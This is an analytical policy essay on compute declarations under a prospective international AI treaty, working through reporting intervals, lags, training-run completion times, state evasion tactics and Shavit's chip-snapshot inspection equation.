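# How Often and How Late States Should Report Compute Under an AI Treaty

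## What states would declare, and when

A compute declaration is a government's statement to an international body, or to other governments, of what AI chips its country holds and how they have been used. A treaty to limit large-scale AI training would probably need such declarations, because no party will limit its training for long if it cannot tell whether the others are doing the same. The date of a declaration matters as well as its content, because even a full and honest account of a country's chips as they stood four months ago is of little use to an inspector trying to catch a three-month training run.

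### Why a treaty would count chips and operations

The AI models at issue are very large sets of numbers, called parameters, and a training run is the computation that sets them. The developer's software feeds data through the model, measures the error in the output, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Engineers count the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication.

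Large training runs need far more computation than a single machine can supply. Computing capacity is often measured in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre chip with a peak speed of about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Suppose a run needs 10²⁶ FLOP and the chips sustain 40 percent of their peak speed, a plausible figure for training. The run would take roughly 8,000 years on one H100, or about five months on 20,000 of them wired together. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines large-scale compute use as thousands of AI chips running for multiple months, and excludes smaller activities from its verification scheme.

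This dependence on hardware means that a treaty can be based on something countable. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, gives five reasons for basing verification on compute. First, frontier models need it, in amounts that have roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Second, large clusters are easy to see. Third, a supplier can withhold chips, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset. Fourth, compute capacity can be measured. Fifth, few companies own enough chips to train frontier models, and one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips. A rule based on these facts could be quite simple. *AI needs trust*, a Lowy Institute essay on AI arms control, gives the example of a cap on the compute that anyone may use to train new models.

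Operations are still only a proxy for the capability of the finished model, which is what worries people. Baker and colleagues concede that even a perfectly verified limit on operations might not address the danger. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues pessimistically assume that better algorithms may quickly raise what a developer can get from a given amount of compute, and that developers will be able to spread a run over several distant data centres with little loss of efficiency. If both assumptions hold, a treaty that requires states to declare only the largest sites will miss runs that matter, and its reporting threshold will have to fall as algorithms improve. More sites would then have to report, which is one reason to keep each report short.

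### Holdings and usage

A declaration can cover holdings and usage. *Holdings* are the AI chips a state or its companies possess on a given date, with their type, number and location. *Usage* is what the chips did over a period, such as the total operations they performed or the training runs they carried out.

A state's declaration of its chips limits what it can plausibly claim about its usage, and vice versa. For example, 50,000 declared H100-equivalents could perform at most 3.8 × 10²⁶ operations over 90 days at peak speed, or about 1.5 × 10²⁶ at 40 percent of peak. If the country declares usage of only 0.5 × 10²⁶ operations, it has to explain why its chips were idle for much of that time. If inspectors find traces of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the country has left chips out of its declaration.

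Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's job along similar lines. The verifier must check that declared uses of compute comply with the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses, which means accounting for what known data centres do and ruling out hidden ones. Usage reports supply the claims for the first check, and comparing them with holdings reports helps to account for the known data centres. Hidden data centres are harder to find because a state that builds one won't declare it, but holdings reports from several countries can expose it indirectly. For example, if an exporter declares a shipment of 10,000 chips and the importer's declared holdings rise by only 6,000, the other 4,000 need to be explained.

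The Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers can get around location-based controls by renting data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction. Under the definition above, rented chips count among the holdings of the country whose company owns them, and the foreign developer is identified only if the usage report names the customer.

Holdings and usage also change at different speeds. A country's stock of chips grows as shipments arrive and data centers are completed. An operator can switch an existing cluster from answering users' questions to training a new model without moving any chips, and in far less time than it takes to build a new cluster. A reporting schedule that suits holdings may therefore be much too slow for usage.

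### Three kinds of message

States could send this information in three forms. A *periodic report* is a full statement due on fixed dates, whether or not anything has changed. An *event notification* is a message due within a set time after a change, such as a chip transfer or the opening of a data centre. An *advance notice* is due a set time before an activity begins.

Periodic reports are the easiest to police because a missing one is obvious. One draft treaty, for example, provides for a chip register on a 90-day cycle. But periodic reports leave gaps between reporting dates. Event notifications fill those gaps, though the absence of a notification may mean either that nothing happened or that a party withheld it. The next full report helps to show which, since the old total plus the notified changes should equal the new total. Nuclear safeguards and arms control treaties combine periodic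 reports with event notifications for much the same reason.

The Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme for advance notice. A developer would notify its own government or a designated international body before training a highly capable model, and the company supplying the compute would confirm the notice before granting access. At first the duty would apply only to large runs. The advantage is that a large run without a notice would be a violation, whatever its purpose. The scheme works less well where the developer owns its data centres, because no separate supplier confirms the notice.

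### Interval, lag and the age of information

Two choices determine the *age of information*, which is how old the recipient's newest data are on any given day. The *reporting interval*, I, is the time between one report's reference date (the date its data describe) and the next. The *reporting lag*, L, is the time between a report's reference date and the date the recipient can read it.

Suppose reports are due every 90 days with a lag of 30 days. A report describes a country's chips as of 31 March, and the recipient can read it on 30 April, when the data are 30 days old. The next reference date is 29 June, but that report arrives only on 29 July. Until then the recipient relies on the 31 March data, which are 120 days old by the time the new report arrives. The age of the newest data then drops back to 30 days.

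The newest data are L days old when a report arrives, and they age until the next report arrives I days later. Their age therefore ranges from L to L + I days. If reports arrive at regular intervals, the average age is L + I/2, which in the example is 30 + 45 = 75 days.

| Interval (days) | Lag (days) | Newest data at their freshest | Newest data at their oldest | Average age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
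| 90 | 30 | 30 | 120 | 75 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 45 |
| 90 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 45 |
| 30 | 90 | 90 | 120 | 105 |

A 90-day schedule with a 30-day lag and a 30-day schedule with a 90-day lag both have a maximum data age of 120 days. The monthly schedule requires three times as many reports, yet its data is older on average, at 105 days rather than 75. Cutting a day from either the interval or the lag lowers the maximum age by a day, but the average age falls by a full day only if the cut is to the lag, and by half a day if it is to the interval.

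Uneven reporting makes the recipient's information older than the formula suggests. If the gaps between reports alternate between 30 and 150 days, the mean gap is still 90, but the average age rises from 75 days to 95 because most days fall within the long gaps. The maximum age rises to 180 days. A single late report also makes the information older. If the July report took 50 days to arrive instead of 30, the age would reach 140 days before the report arrived.

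If an operator moves chips on 1 April, the day after the reference date, the move first appears in the data for 29 June. The recipient reads those data on 29 July, 119 days after the move. If the operator had moved the chips on 31 March, the recipient would have known within 30 days. A party planning a covert run, meaning a training run that breaks the treaty and is hidden from the other parties, would naturally start just after a reference date, so the maximum age is a safer figure to plan with than the average.

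Event notifications have no interval, so if the deadline is ten days and the party meets it, the recipient learns of every change within ten days. Advance notice has a negative lag, because the message arrives before the event it describes.

### Who reads the data, and when

A treaty could send declarations to an *inspectorate* (the international body that receives and checks them), to the other parties and to the public, each with its own lag. With a 90-day interval, for instance, the inspectorate might read the data after 15 days, the other governments after 90 and the public after 360. The inspectorate's newest data would then be between 15 and 105 days old, the governments' between 90 and 180, and the public's between 360 and 450. Even the shortest lag includes time for domestic reporting, because companies own many of the chips and have to report to their government before it can report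 to anyone else.

Separate lags are attractive because prompt data help verification but also help rivals. An inspectorate that learns of an unexplained cluster while the chips are still training can ask questions, request a visit or alert the other parties. After the run has finished, it can only document what happened. But a competitor can learn from a fresh holdings report how fast a country is building up and where the buildings are, and fresh usage data might show that a major run has just begun. The Scientific Advisory Board warns that even the most basic facts, such as location or compute capacity, could inadvertently leak other strategically sensitive information. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, in which the openness needed to show compliance is believed to make a state less secure. They regard it as the central political challenge for some of the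 agreements they examine.

How much a prompt report reveals depends on what rivals already know. Harack and colleagues note that states can use satellite imagery and intelligence to follow the broad shape of another country's investment in compute and electric power. A prompt count of chips at a large, well-known site may therefore reveal little. But other states have no reliable way to see from outside what the chips are computing, so declaring usage data adds the most to verification and also reveals the most to rivals.

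Letting the inspectorate see declarations sooner than the other parties eases the conflict, provided they trust it to keep the information secret. The Lowy Institute's essay points out that a verifier with its own frontier laboratories could go easy on them, or use inspections to spy on competitors' methods. Technology may eventually reduce the need for trust. Baker and colleagues would prefer states to declare their compute use through tools that preserve confidentiality, but many of the technologies they describe do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. The Scientific Advisory Board expects verification to begin with simpler methods such as cryptographic audit trails and self-reporting, though it adds that self-reporting does not replace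 outside oversight. Verification in the first years of a treaty would therefore probably depend heavily on ordinary declarations, which makes their timing important.

### The position in December 2026

No agreement in force appears to oblige states to declare AI chips or compute to one another. The closest thing to an official request for such a system is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a joint statement in September by leaders from some twenty countries and the European Commission. It asked UN members to explore an institution able to set standards and enable verification. The United States, China and Britain had not joined when Stanciuc (2026) wrote *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Britain did join the nine governments and nine companies behind the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*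 (2026), signed on 9 November, which covers model evaluation, incident reporting and information sharing but not chip declarations. Ten days later, at talks in Shenzhen, President Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while President Xi called for human control of the technology, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The most recent call is the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), of 30 November. Britain wants a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during its G20 presidency in 2027, but none of the four guardrails it proposes is a compute declaration. With no declarations between states to study, any argument about their timing has to rest on proposals, calculations about chips and training runs, and analogy with older treaties.

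## How quickly a prohibited training run can finish

With quarterly reports, an inspectorate would have several chances to notice a prohibited training run that lasts nine months, but it would probably miss one that lasts three days. Treaty drafters therefore need a rough idea of how long such a run takes before they choose a reporting interval or lag.

### Calculating the completion time

*Completion time* is how long a training run of a given size takes on a given number of chips:

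completion time = training operations / (chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips sustain over a whole training run. They lose the rest to waiting for data, exchanging results and recovering from faults. An H100-equivalent peaks at 990 trillion operations a second and, at 40 percent utilisation, sustains 396 trillion. A cluster of 10,000 therefore performs about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and finishes a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days.

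| Size of run | 1,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 days | 2.9 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 292 days | 29 days | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 8 years | 292 days | 29 days | 2.9 days |

The assumptions behind the table could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware and models, puts the H100's peak at 1,979 trillion operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise than 16-bit but twice as fast. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) assumed 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilisation when costing training runs. Under those assumptions, the 29-day runs in the table would take 12 days. A badly managed cluster at 20 percent utilisation and 16-bit precision would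 need 58 days. An assessor who wants a margin of safety should use the 12-day figure.

The shortest times in the table are probably too short. Training proceeds in steps, and the chips must share their results after each step before starting the next. If a developer spreads a small run over a million chips, each chip has so little to do per step that it spends most of its time waiting. Very large runs may eventually meet a similar limit. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* examines this limit for runs past 10²⁸ FLOP and suggests that processing much more data in each step could get around it. The 42 minutes is best seen as a lower bound, and the run might take hours or days.

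### Run lengths and cluster sizes in 2026

Commercial developers train for months. Epoch AI found that training time for 38 frontier language models released since 2020 has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year. An Epoch researcher, commenting on *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, wrote that recent large runs, such as Llama 3's, often took up to 90 days.

Epoch AI expects training runs to stop getting longer once they reach about nine months. This expectation rests on an argument from its earlier work *The Longest Training Run* that a developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms to overtake one who began a very long run earlier. The median estimate of the limit is 8.6 months, and the trend reaches it in May 2027, with a 90 percent interval of August 2025 to September 2029. Working back along the trend from May 2027 gives roughly seven and a half months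 for a frontier run at the end of 2026.

A treaty should allow for a violator finishing much sooner than commercial developers, who train for months because they want the largest model they can afford. A violator only has to exceed the treaty's limit, which may be far below the frontier. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who want governments to halt the advance towards superintelligence, would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest known run, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, or 500 times as much. A cluster that needed 150 days for a run the size of Grok 4's would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over seven hours.

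Clusters have grown much faster than run times. In September 2024 the largest AI data centre, Colossus 1, had a capacity of 100,000 H100-equivalents. By November 2026 Colossus 2, in Memphis, had about 1.5 million, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). On the table's assumptions, Colossus 1 would have needed a month for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and Colossus 2 would need two days. (Epoch converts other chips to H100-equivalents by their 8-bit speed, so a count based on 16-bit speed might differ somewhat.)

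A whole site may not be available for one run. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) notes that operators can run many workloads side by side or divide a site among several users. Even a tenth of Colossus 2, however, could complete 10²⁶ FLOP in under three weeks. The Chinese sites that Epoch has measured are smaller than Colossus 2. Epoch estimates that Alibaba's Zhangbei site has about 130,000 H100-equivalents, and its *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates 81,000 at a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. The Huawei site would need 36 days for 10²⁶ FLOP and less than four days for 10²⁵.

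### What shortens the clock

The simplest way to finish sooner is to use more chips. The capacity of the largest data centre has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, though Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Developers have used much of the extra capacity to train bigger models, and the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year. A treaty that capped the size of runs would rule out that use, but a violator could instead use the capacity to finish a run sooner.

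Better algorithms and better training data reduce the operations needed to reach a level of capability. Nobody knows the rate with much confidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found a two- to sixfold improvement a year. The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is about tenfold, with an 80 percent interval from two to fifty. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates sixtyfold, which would halve the necessary compute every two months. Suppose reaching a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, or 292 days on 10,000 chips. A year from now, the same chips could reach it in 97 days with threefold progress, 29 days with tenfold, and five days with sixtyfold.

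The highest of these rates may overstate what a small hidden programme would gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured progress comes from a few innovations that help more as the amount of compute grows. In one comparison, a modern transformer (the design behind today's language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as an older type of network at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. But the experiments were tiny, and the paper extrapolates from them across about five orders of magnitude. Epoch's article also attributes much of the progress to better data, which a small programme could perhaps use as well as a large one could.

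As algorithms improve, training a model to a given capability takes fewer operations. If the parties lower the treaty's threshold to keep pace, inspectors will have to catch smaller runs, which finish sooner. Cutting the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP reduces the time a run at the threshold takes on 10,000 chips from 29 days to about three. The parties may have little warning that a cut is needed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the necessary operations by a factor of 7.2, equal to around two years of ordinary progress in one step.

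A violator can also start from an existing model. If the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP and a developer has a lawful model that took 9 × 10²⁵, the developer needs only another 10²⁵ to reach the limit. That takes three days on 100,000 chips, compared with 29 days for a new model. Whether this extra training breaks the treaty depends on whether the limit counts operations from earlier runs, so the treaty text should make that clear.

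Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an older one, can save even more. Epoch's article cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the older model's capabilities for 3 percent of the compute. A saving that large would cut a 292-day run to about nine days. But DistilBERT was an early, small model, and it was slightly less capable than the older model. Distillation seems more useful to a party trying to catch up than to one trying to build something more capable than any existing model.

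### What lengthens it for a hidden programme

A party that hides its chips will usually have fewer of them, so its training run will take longer. At 40 percent utilisation, about 4,000 H100-equivalents would take two years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) uses a two-year horizon for covert runs by an evader who hides small clusters behind the electricity meters of larger users. Each small cluster is easier to hide, but the evader needs more sites, and more people will know about them.

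Capping the size of unmonitored clusters would make a prohibited run take even longer. Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of any concentration of chips above 16 H100-equivalents. A single cluster at that cap would need five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. To go faster, a violator would have to exceed the cap or link many clusters.

Splitting a training run between data centres has traditionally slowed it down. Chips in one data centre exchange huge amounts of data over very fast connections. If the violator uses several sites, some of that data has to travel over slower lines while the chips sit idle. This lowers utilisation in the formula, and a fall from 40 percent to 10 percent would lengthen a 29-day run to nearly four months. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reported the view that the internet was too slow and unreliable for frontier training,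 though training across several small data centres might be possible.

Slow links between data centres are becoming less of an obstacle. The DiLoCo family of methods lets parts of a model train for longer between exchanges. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind version for distant data centres with lower bandwidth between them. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches an enormous run spread across data centres near 23 gas power plants, but assumes a company building openly and at great expense. Epoch AI notes that training across several campuses is still uncommon and that developers have demonstrated it only below frontier scale. An assessor might reasonably assume that slow links would cause a hidden programme some delay, but should not count on the delay lasting.

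### Why a late discovery may not undo the harm

Once a prohibited run has finished, the other parties have to deal with its weights (the model's parameters), which are easy to move and copy. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) estimates that the weights of the top open models take up around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a proposal for monitoring AI chips, Shavit (2023) concedes that the weights from an illegal run could "be copied undetectably" after the run ends. Nuclear inspectors also plan around the time a violator would need, but plutonium, unlike weights, cannot be copied.

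Even a government that had deleted every copy would struggle to prove it. Ordinary training puts many copies of the weights on many chips, and developers save checkpoints, snapshots of the partly trained model, as they go. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. He adds that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on a few. To prevent anyone from using it, governments would have to watch much smaller clusters than they needed to during training.

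Discovering a run just before it ends may also be too late, because the developer can resume from a saved checkpoint. If inspectors interrupt a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when it is 90 percent complete, the developer may still have a checkpoint that needs only 10²⁴ more FLOP. A hidden site with 1,000 chips could finish the training in a month.

Late discovery still has some value. Under Shavit's proposal, chips would log traces of their activity, and inspectors would use the logs to determine whether the owner had carried out an illegal run in the past few months. The proposal assumes a violator who will cheat only if it can still appear compliant. Near-certain discovery might deter such a violator, even if it came after the run. It would do less to deter a government that expected the benefits of the finished model to outweigh the penalties. For a model that is already dangerous, Barnett recommends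 monitoring how its developer uses its chips and watching for attempts to remove the weights, but he acknowledges that someone may have removed copies before the monitoring began.

### Declared chips and hidden chips

A violator could use declared chips or hidden ones. Declared chips allow the faster run because they are already connected in large clusters. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the worry that leaving AI chips in existence makes a violator's breakout time too short. If the parties dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more.

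A prohibited training run can use declared chips without moving them, so reports of chip holdings do little to expose it, and the evidence has to come from chip usage. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors check the register, and the operator then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

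The accounts have to be quite accurate. A site with 100,000 chips has nine million chip-days in a 90-day period, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP uses about 292,000 of them, or 3 percent. An operator could hide that much under a vague entry for maintenance or testing. Over 30 days, the same run would use 10 percent of the chip-days and be harder to disguise. But the run takes only three days on the full site, so even a monthly usage report would normally arrive after it had finished. Stopping it would require advance notice of large runs or continuous monitoring.

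A violator with hidden chips will leave them out of its usage reports, so the useful evidence lies instead in holdings reports and in records of production and transfers. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to searching for secret data centres. The other parties can also detect the violation before training begins, from the time the violator diverts the chips. Epoch AI assumes about three months between the sale of chips and their use. If a hidden programme also takes about three months to install 10,000 diverted chips, and then 29 days to train a model of 10²⁵ FLOP, the other parties have about four months from the diversion to the end of the run. A holdings report that is several weeks old could therefore still be useful.

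Chips that a state hid before the treaty took effect give no such warning, because the state has no later transfer to report. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips. Epoch estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Half a percent of that stock is about 100,000, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a month if a state could gather the chips in one place and power them unnoticed. Frequent reports on declared chips would not reveal such a run. The parties would have to find the hidden chips by comparing the first declarations with old sales records, or through inspections and intelligence.

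## How to calculate the longest acceptable reporting interval

A government that breaks a compute treaty will probably lie in its reports. If it trains a prohibited model on declared chips, it will describe the work as lawful, and if it uses hidden chips, it will leave them out. Even frequent declarations won't expose a violation by themselves, but they commit the government to specific claims that inspections, sensors or intelligence may later contradict. The reporting interval must be short enough to give the inspectorate time to find a contradiction and act on it.

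### What inspectors can do with a false report

Suppose a government reports that 20,000 chips at one site were used in April to answer users' questions, when they were used to train a prohibited model. The report gives inspectors a claim to test. Scher and Thiergart suggest re-running part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. They also expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective, since an engineer at the site may know what the chips were doing in April. They are less hopeful about inferring a chip's work from its power consumption when the violator is a well-resourced state. Without the April report, the government could wait to see what the inspectors had found and then invent an explanation to fit.

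A holdings report gives inspectors a list of chips to sample. Under Shavit's proposal, an inspector picks a chip at random and checks its serial number, which shows whether the owner still has it or has secretly resold it. If inspectors find an AI chip that should be on the list and isn't, they can establish a breach without learning what the chip was computing. Shavit says that refusing an inspection would itself suggest guilt, as it does in a financial audit.

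Owners of sites below the reporting threshold don't have to report, so inspectors have no claims to check. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run.

### The time budget for stopping a run

An inspectorate may want to stop a prohibited run, or to prove afterwards that it took place. Stopping a run is much harder, because the inspectorate has to detect it and intervene before it finishes.

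In the worst case, a run starts just after a reference date, and the inspectorate first reads data on it one interval plus one lag later. It then needs time to compare the report with other evidence and perhaps visit the site, and the parties need time to respond, for example by pressing the government to shut the cluster down. They can stop the run only if

interval + lag + checking time + response time ≤ completion time

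The longest acceptable interval is therefore the completion time minus the lag, the checking time and the response time.

A run of 10²⁵ FLOP on 10,000 H100-equivalents lasts about 29 days. If the reporting lag, the checking and the response take a week each, they take 21 days in total, so the reporting interval can be at most 8 days. Suppose the run starts on 1 March, just after a reference date. It first appears in the data for 9 March, which the inspectorate reads on 16 March. The inspectors finish checking on 23 March, and the parties act by 30 March, the day the run would have ended.

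On 100,000 chips, the same run takes about 3 days. No periodic report, even a daily one, is fast enough to stop it, because the lag, checking and response take three weeks. Even if each took only a day, together they would last as long as the run and leave no time for the reporting interval.

| Completion time | Longest interval if lag, checking and response total 21 days | If they total 9 days | If they total 3 days |
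|---|---|---|---|
| 292 days | 271 days | 283 days | 289 days |
| 58 days | 37 days | 49 days | 55 days |
| 29 days | 8 days | 20 days | 26 days |
| 12 days | None | 3 days | 9 days |
| 3 days | None | None | None |

The rows for 58, 29 and 12 days use the three estimates of how long a 10²⁵ FLOP run takes on 10,000 chips. On the cautious 12-day estimate, allowing a week each for lag, checking and response is too slow at any reporting interval, because the delays total 21 days. If the parties can cut that total to 9 days, the longest acceptable interval for a 29-day run rises from 8 days to 20, so about 18 reports a year are needed instead of 46.

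The inequality is optimistic in several ways. It assumes the first report after a run starts is enough to reveal it, but by 9 March the run in the example has performed only 28 percent of its operations, or about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An inspectorate that queried only discrepancies above 10²⁵ FLOP would miss it. To catch a run before it finishes, Shavit advises setting the detection threshold at a fraction of the prohibited size and sampling chips on a rolling basis.

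Inspectors may also miss the discrepancy the first time. If they have an independent 50 percent chance of noticing it in each report, they need four reports to be at least 90 percent sure of catching it. Four intervals then have to fit into the 8 days, so reports would be due every 2 days. Stopping a run on its last day also achieves little if the developer keeps a checkpoint and can finish the run elsewhere. If the parties want to stop the 29-day run by its halfway point, they have 14.5 days. They can't do that with delays of 21 days, and with delays of 9 days the interval can be at most 5.5 days.

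Hidden chips allow a longer reporting interval if their diversion leaves a trace in the reports. If installation takes 90 days, a 29-day training run ends about 119 days after the diversion. Subtracting 21 days for delays leaves a maximum of 98 days between holdings reports, so quarterly reports would be frequent enough. If the training takes only 12 days, the maximum falls to 81 days, and quarterly reports would be slightly too infrequent.

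For very fast runs on declared chips, the remaining options are advance notice and continuous monitoring. If checking and response take two weeks, a developer planning a 3-day run would have to give at least 11 days' notice for the parties to stop the run before it ended, and 14 days' notice for them to prevent it from starting. A violator will not give notice, so the inspectorate still needs another way to detect the run.

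Continuous monitoring brings the interval and lag close to zero, but checking and response must still fit into 3 days. An international body would find that hard if it had to consult governments first. Hardware that prevents large runs would avoid this problem. Scher and Thiergart consider limits on the data flowing in and out of a group of chips especially promising. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast links to one another and an outside link adequate for sending text to users but far too slow for joining a large training run. They also describe secure processors that could control which chips an AI chip exchanges data with. In 2024, they thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

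### Proving a run afterwards

If the parties only want proof, the completion time no longer sets the deadline, and they can choose how long after a run to wait for it. For a run of a few days that falls entirely between two reference dates, the interval, lag and checking time together must not exceed that wait. With a 180-day wait and a week each for lag and checking, the interval could be up to 166 days.

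Getting the proof is harder. Shavit's 2023 paper is an early proposal for how to do it. Firmware on each chip would pause the chip at random moments and copy the part of the model's weights in its memory. The owner would store the copy, called a snapshot, and the chip would log a commitment, a short code that inspectors could later use to check that the snapshot hadn't been changed, but that doesn't reveal its content. The owner would then have to account for each snapshot with records of the training run that produced it. Since a government might tamper with the firmware or hide some of the logs, inspectors would also examine a random sample of the chips, and the paper includes an equation for how many they would have to examine.

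Shavit's equation gives the size of that sample:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × Tₘ)))] × (Tₘ / T)

The symbols are:

- s, the number of chips the inspectors examine in each monitoring period
- p, the probability with which they want to catch the run
- H, the size of the run in FLOP
- a, the number of FLOP one chip can perform in a day
- T, the length of the run in days
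- C, the number of chips the owner has
- f, the average number of snapshots a chip saves each day
- Tₘ, the length of the monitoring period in days, which is also how soon after the end of the run the inspectors want to catch it

A run of H FLOP that lasts T days needs at least H / (a × T) chips. Dividing this number by C gives the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part. A chip that took part helps inspectors only if it saved a snapshot, and the chance that it saved at least one in a monitoring period is 1 − e^(−f × Tₘ). Multiplying the two chances gives the probability that a single inspection finds proof. The fraction in square brackets is the number of inspections needed to reduce the chance that they all miss to 1 − p. Inspectors can spread these inspections over the whole run, so multiplying by Tₘ / T gives the number for each monitoring period.

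One of Shavit's examples is a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP by an owner with 100,000 H100s. At peak speed the run takes about 115,000 chip-days, so 314 chips, or about one in 320 of the owner's chips, could complete it in a year. The table shows how many inspections are needed, according to the equation, for a 90 percent chance of catching the run.

| Monitoring period | Chance that a participating chip saved a snapshot in the period | Inspections per period | Inspections per year | Inspections per year with one snapshot a day |
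|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | More than 99.9% | 181 | 732 | 732 |
| 30 days | 95% | 63 | 771 | 732 |
| 7 days | 50% | 28 | 1,456 | 733 |
| 1 day | 10% | 21 | About 7,700 | 1,159 |

All columns but the last are based on 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, or one every ten days on average. Nearly every participating chip will have saved a snapshot within 90 days, and most within 30, so moving from quarterly to monthly monitoring adds only 5 percent to the work. Within a week, only half of the chips will have saved one, so inspectors have to examine twice as many. Within a day, nine out of ten participating chips will have saved nothing incriminating.

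More frequent snapshots avoid most of the extra inspections that shorter monitoring periods require. With daily snapshots, weekly monitoring needs hardly more inspections than quarterly monitoring. But all the chips in a training run may have to wait while one of them saves its snapshot, so Shavit would keep snapshots as infrequent as inspectors can tolerate.

The figure of 7,700 is too high for a run that lasts a year. The equation counts only the snapshots each chip saves in one monitoring period, but as Shavit notes, old snapshots stay on the chip, so later inspections are more likely to find one. With old snapshots included, daily sampling would need only about 750 inspections a year. The weekly figure is a better guide, because a violator could choose a short run. To finish the same run in one week, a violator would need about 16,000 chips, half of which would have saved a snapshot by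 the end. Inspectors would need about 27 inspections that week, a rate of 1,400 a year.

Two other assumptions affect the inspection workload in opposite directions. Shavit assumes the violator runs every chip at peak speed. At a more realistic 40 percent of peak, the run would occupy two and a half times as many chips, and about 290 inspections a year would be enough with quarterly monitoring. But a snapshot from the first H operations doesn't prove a violation, since the developer might have stopped at the limit. The guarantee therefore covers only runs of at least 2H. To be confident of catching runs of size H, inspectors have to use H/2 in the equation, which roughly doubles the workload.

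Inspectors sample chips from the list in the holdings report. With a 90-day reporting interval and a 30-day lag, a newly bought chip could be in use for up to 120 days before it appeared on that list. Its snapshots would still exist when inspectors could select it, so the delay would only postpone the proof.

A worldwide inspection system would need a fairly modest staff. Shavit considered 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and estimated that inspectors would have to examine 232,000 a year to catch a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear facilities, had 280 active inspectors in 2021. Shavit's 10 million chips are equivalent to 30 million H100s, more than the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had sold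 by the end of 2025, so the estimate is not yet too low.

The design is less certain than the arithmetic, and Shavit presents it as an outline with open problems. Firmware cannot easily distinguish training from other heavy computation, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features. Inspectors also need a reliable way to verify an owner's training records, because without one a snapshot proves little. The equation is therefore more useful for comparing monitoring periods than for deciding how many inspectors to hire.

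Whether a 90 percent chance of detection is enough depends on what the violator stands to gain and lose. According to *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus 2004), a state that gains d by cheating undetected and loses b when caught will comply as long as the probability of detection exceeds d / (b + d). A 90 percent chance therefore deters a state whose possible gain is less than nine times its possible loss. A 99 percent chance would deter a state whose possible gain is less than 99 times its possible loss, and would require only twice as many inspections. But the condition assumes that a state loses something when caught. No probability of detection will deter a state that would still come out ahead after being caught.

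### Fixed and unpredictable dates

The time budget assumes that the violator knows the reference dates and starts just after one of them. An obvious remedy is to make the dates unpredictable. Game theorists have studied unpredictable timing since the 1960s, mostly for arms control and nuclear inspections. In a typical model, a thorough inspection at the end of the year is certain to find any violation, and the inspector can make a limited number of extra visits before then. The violator chooses when to start and wants to stay undetected for as long as possible.

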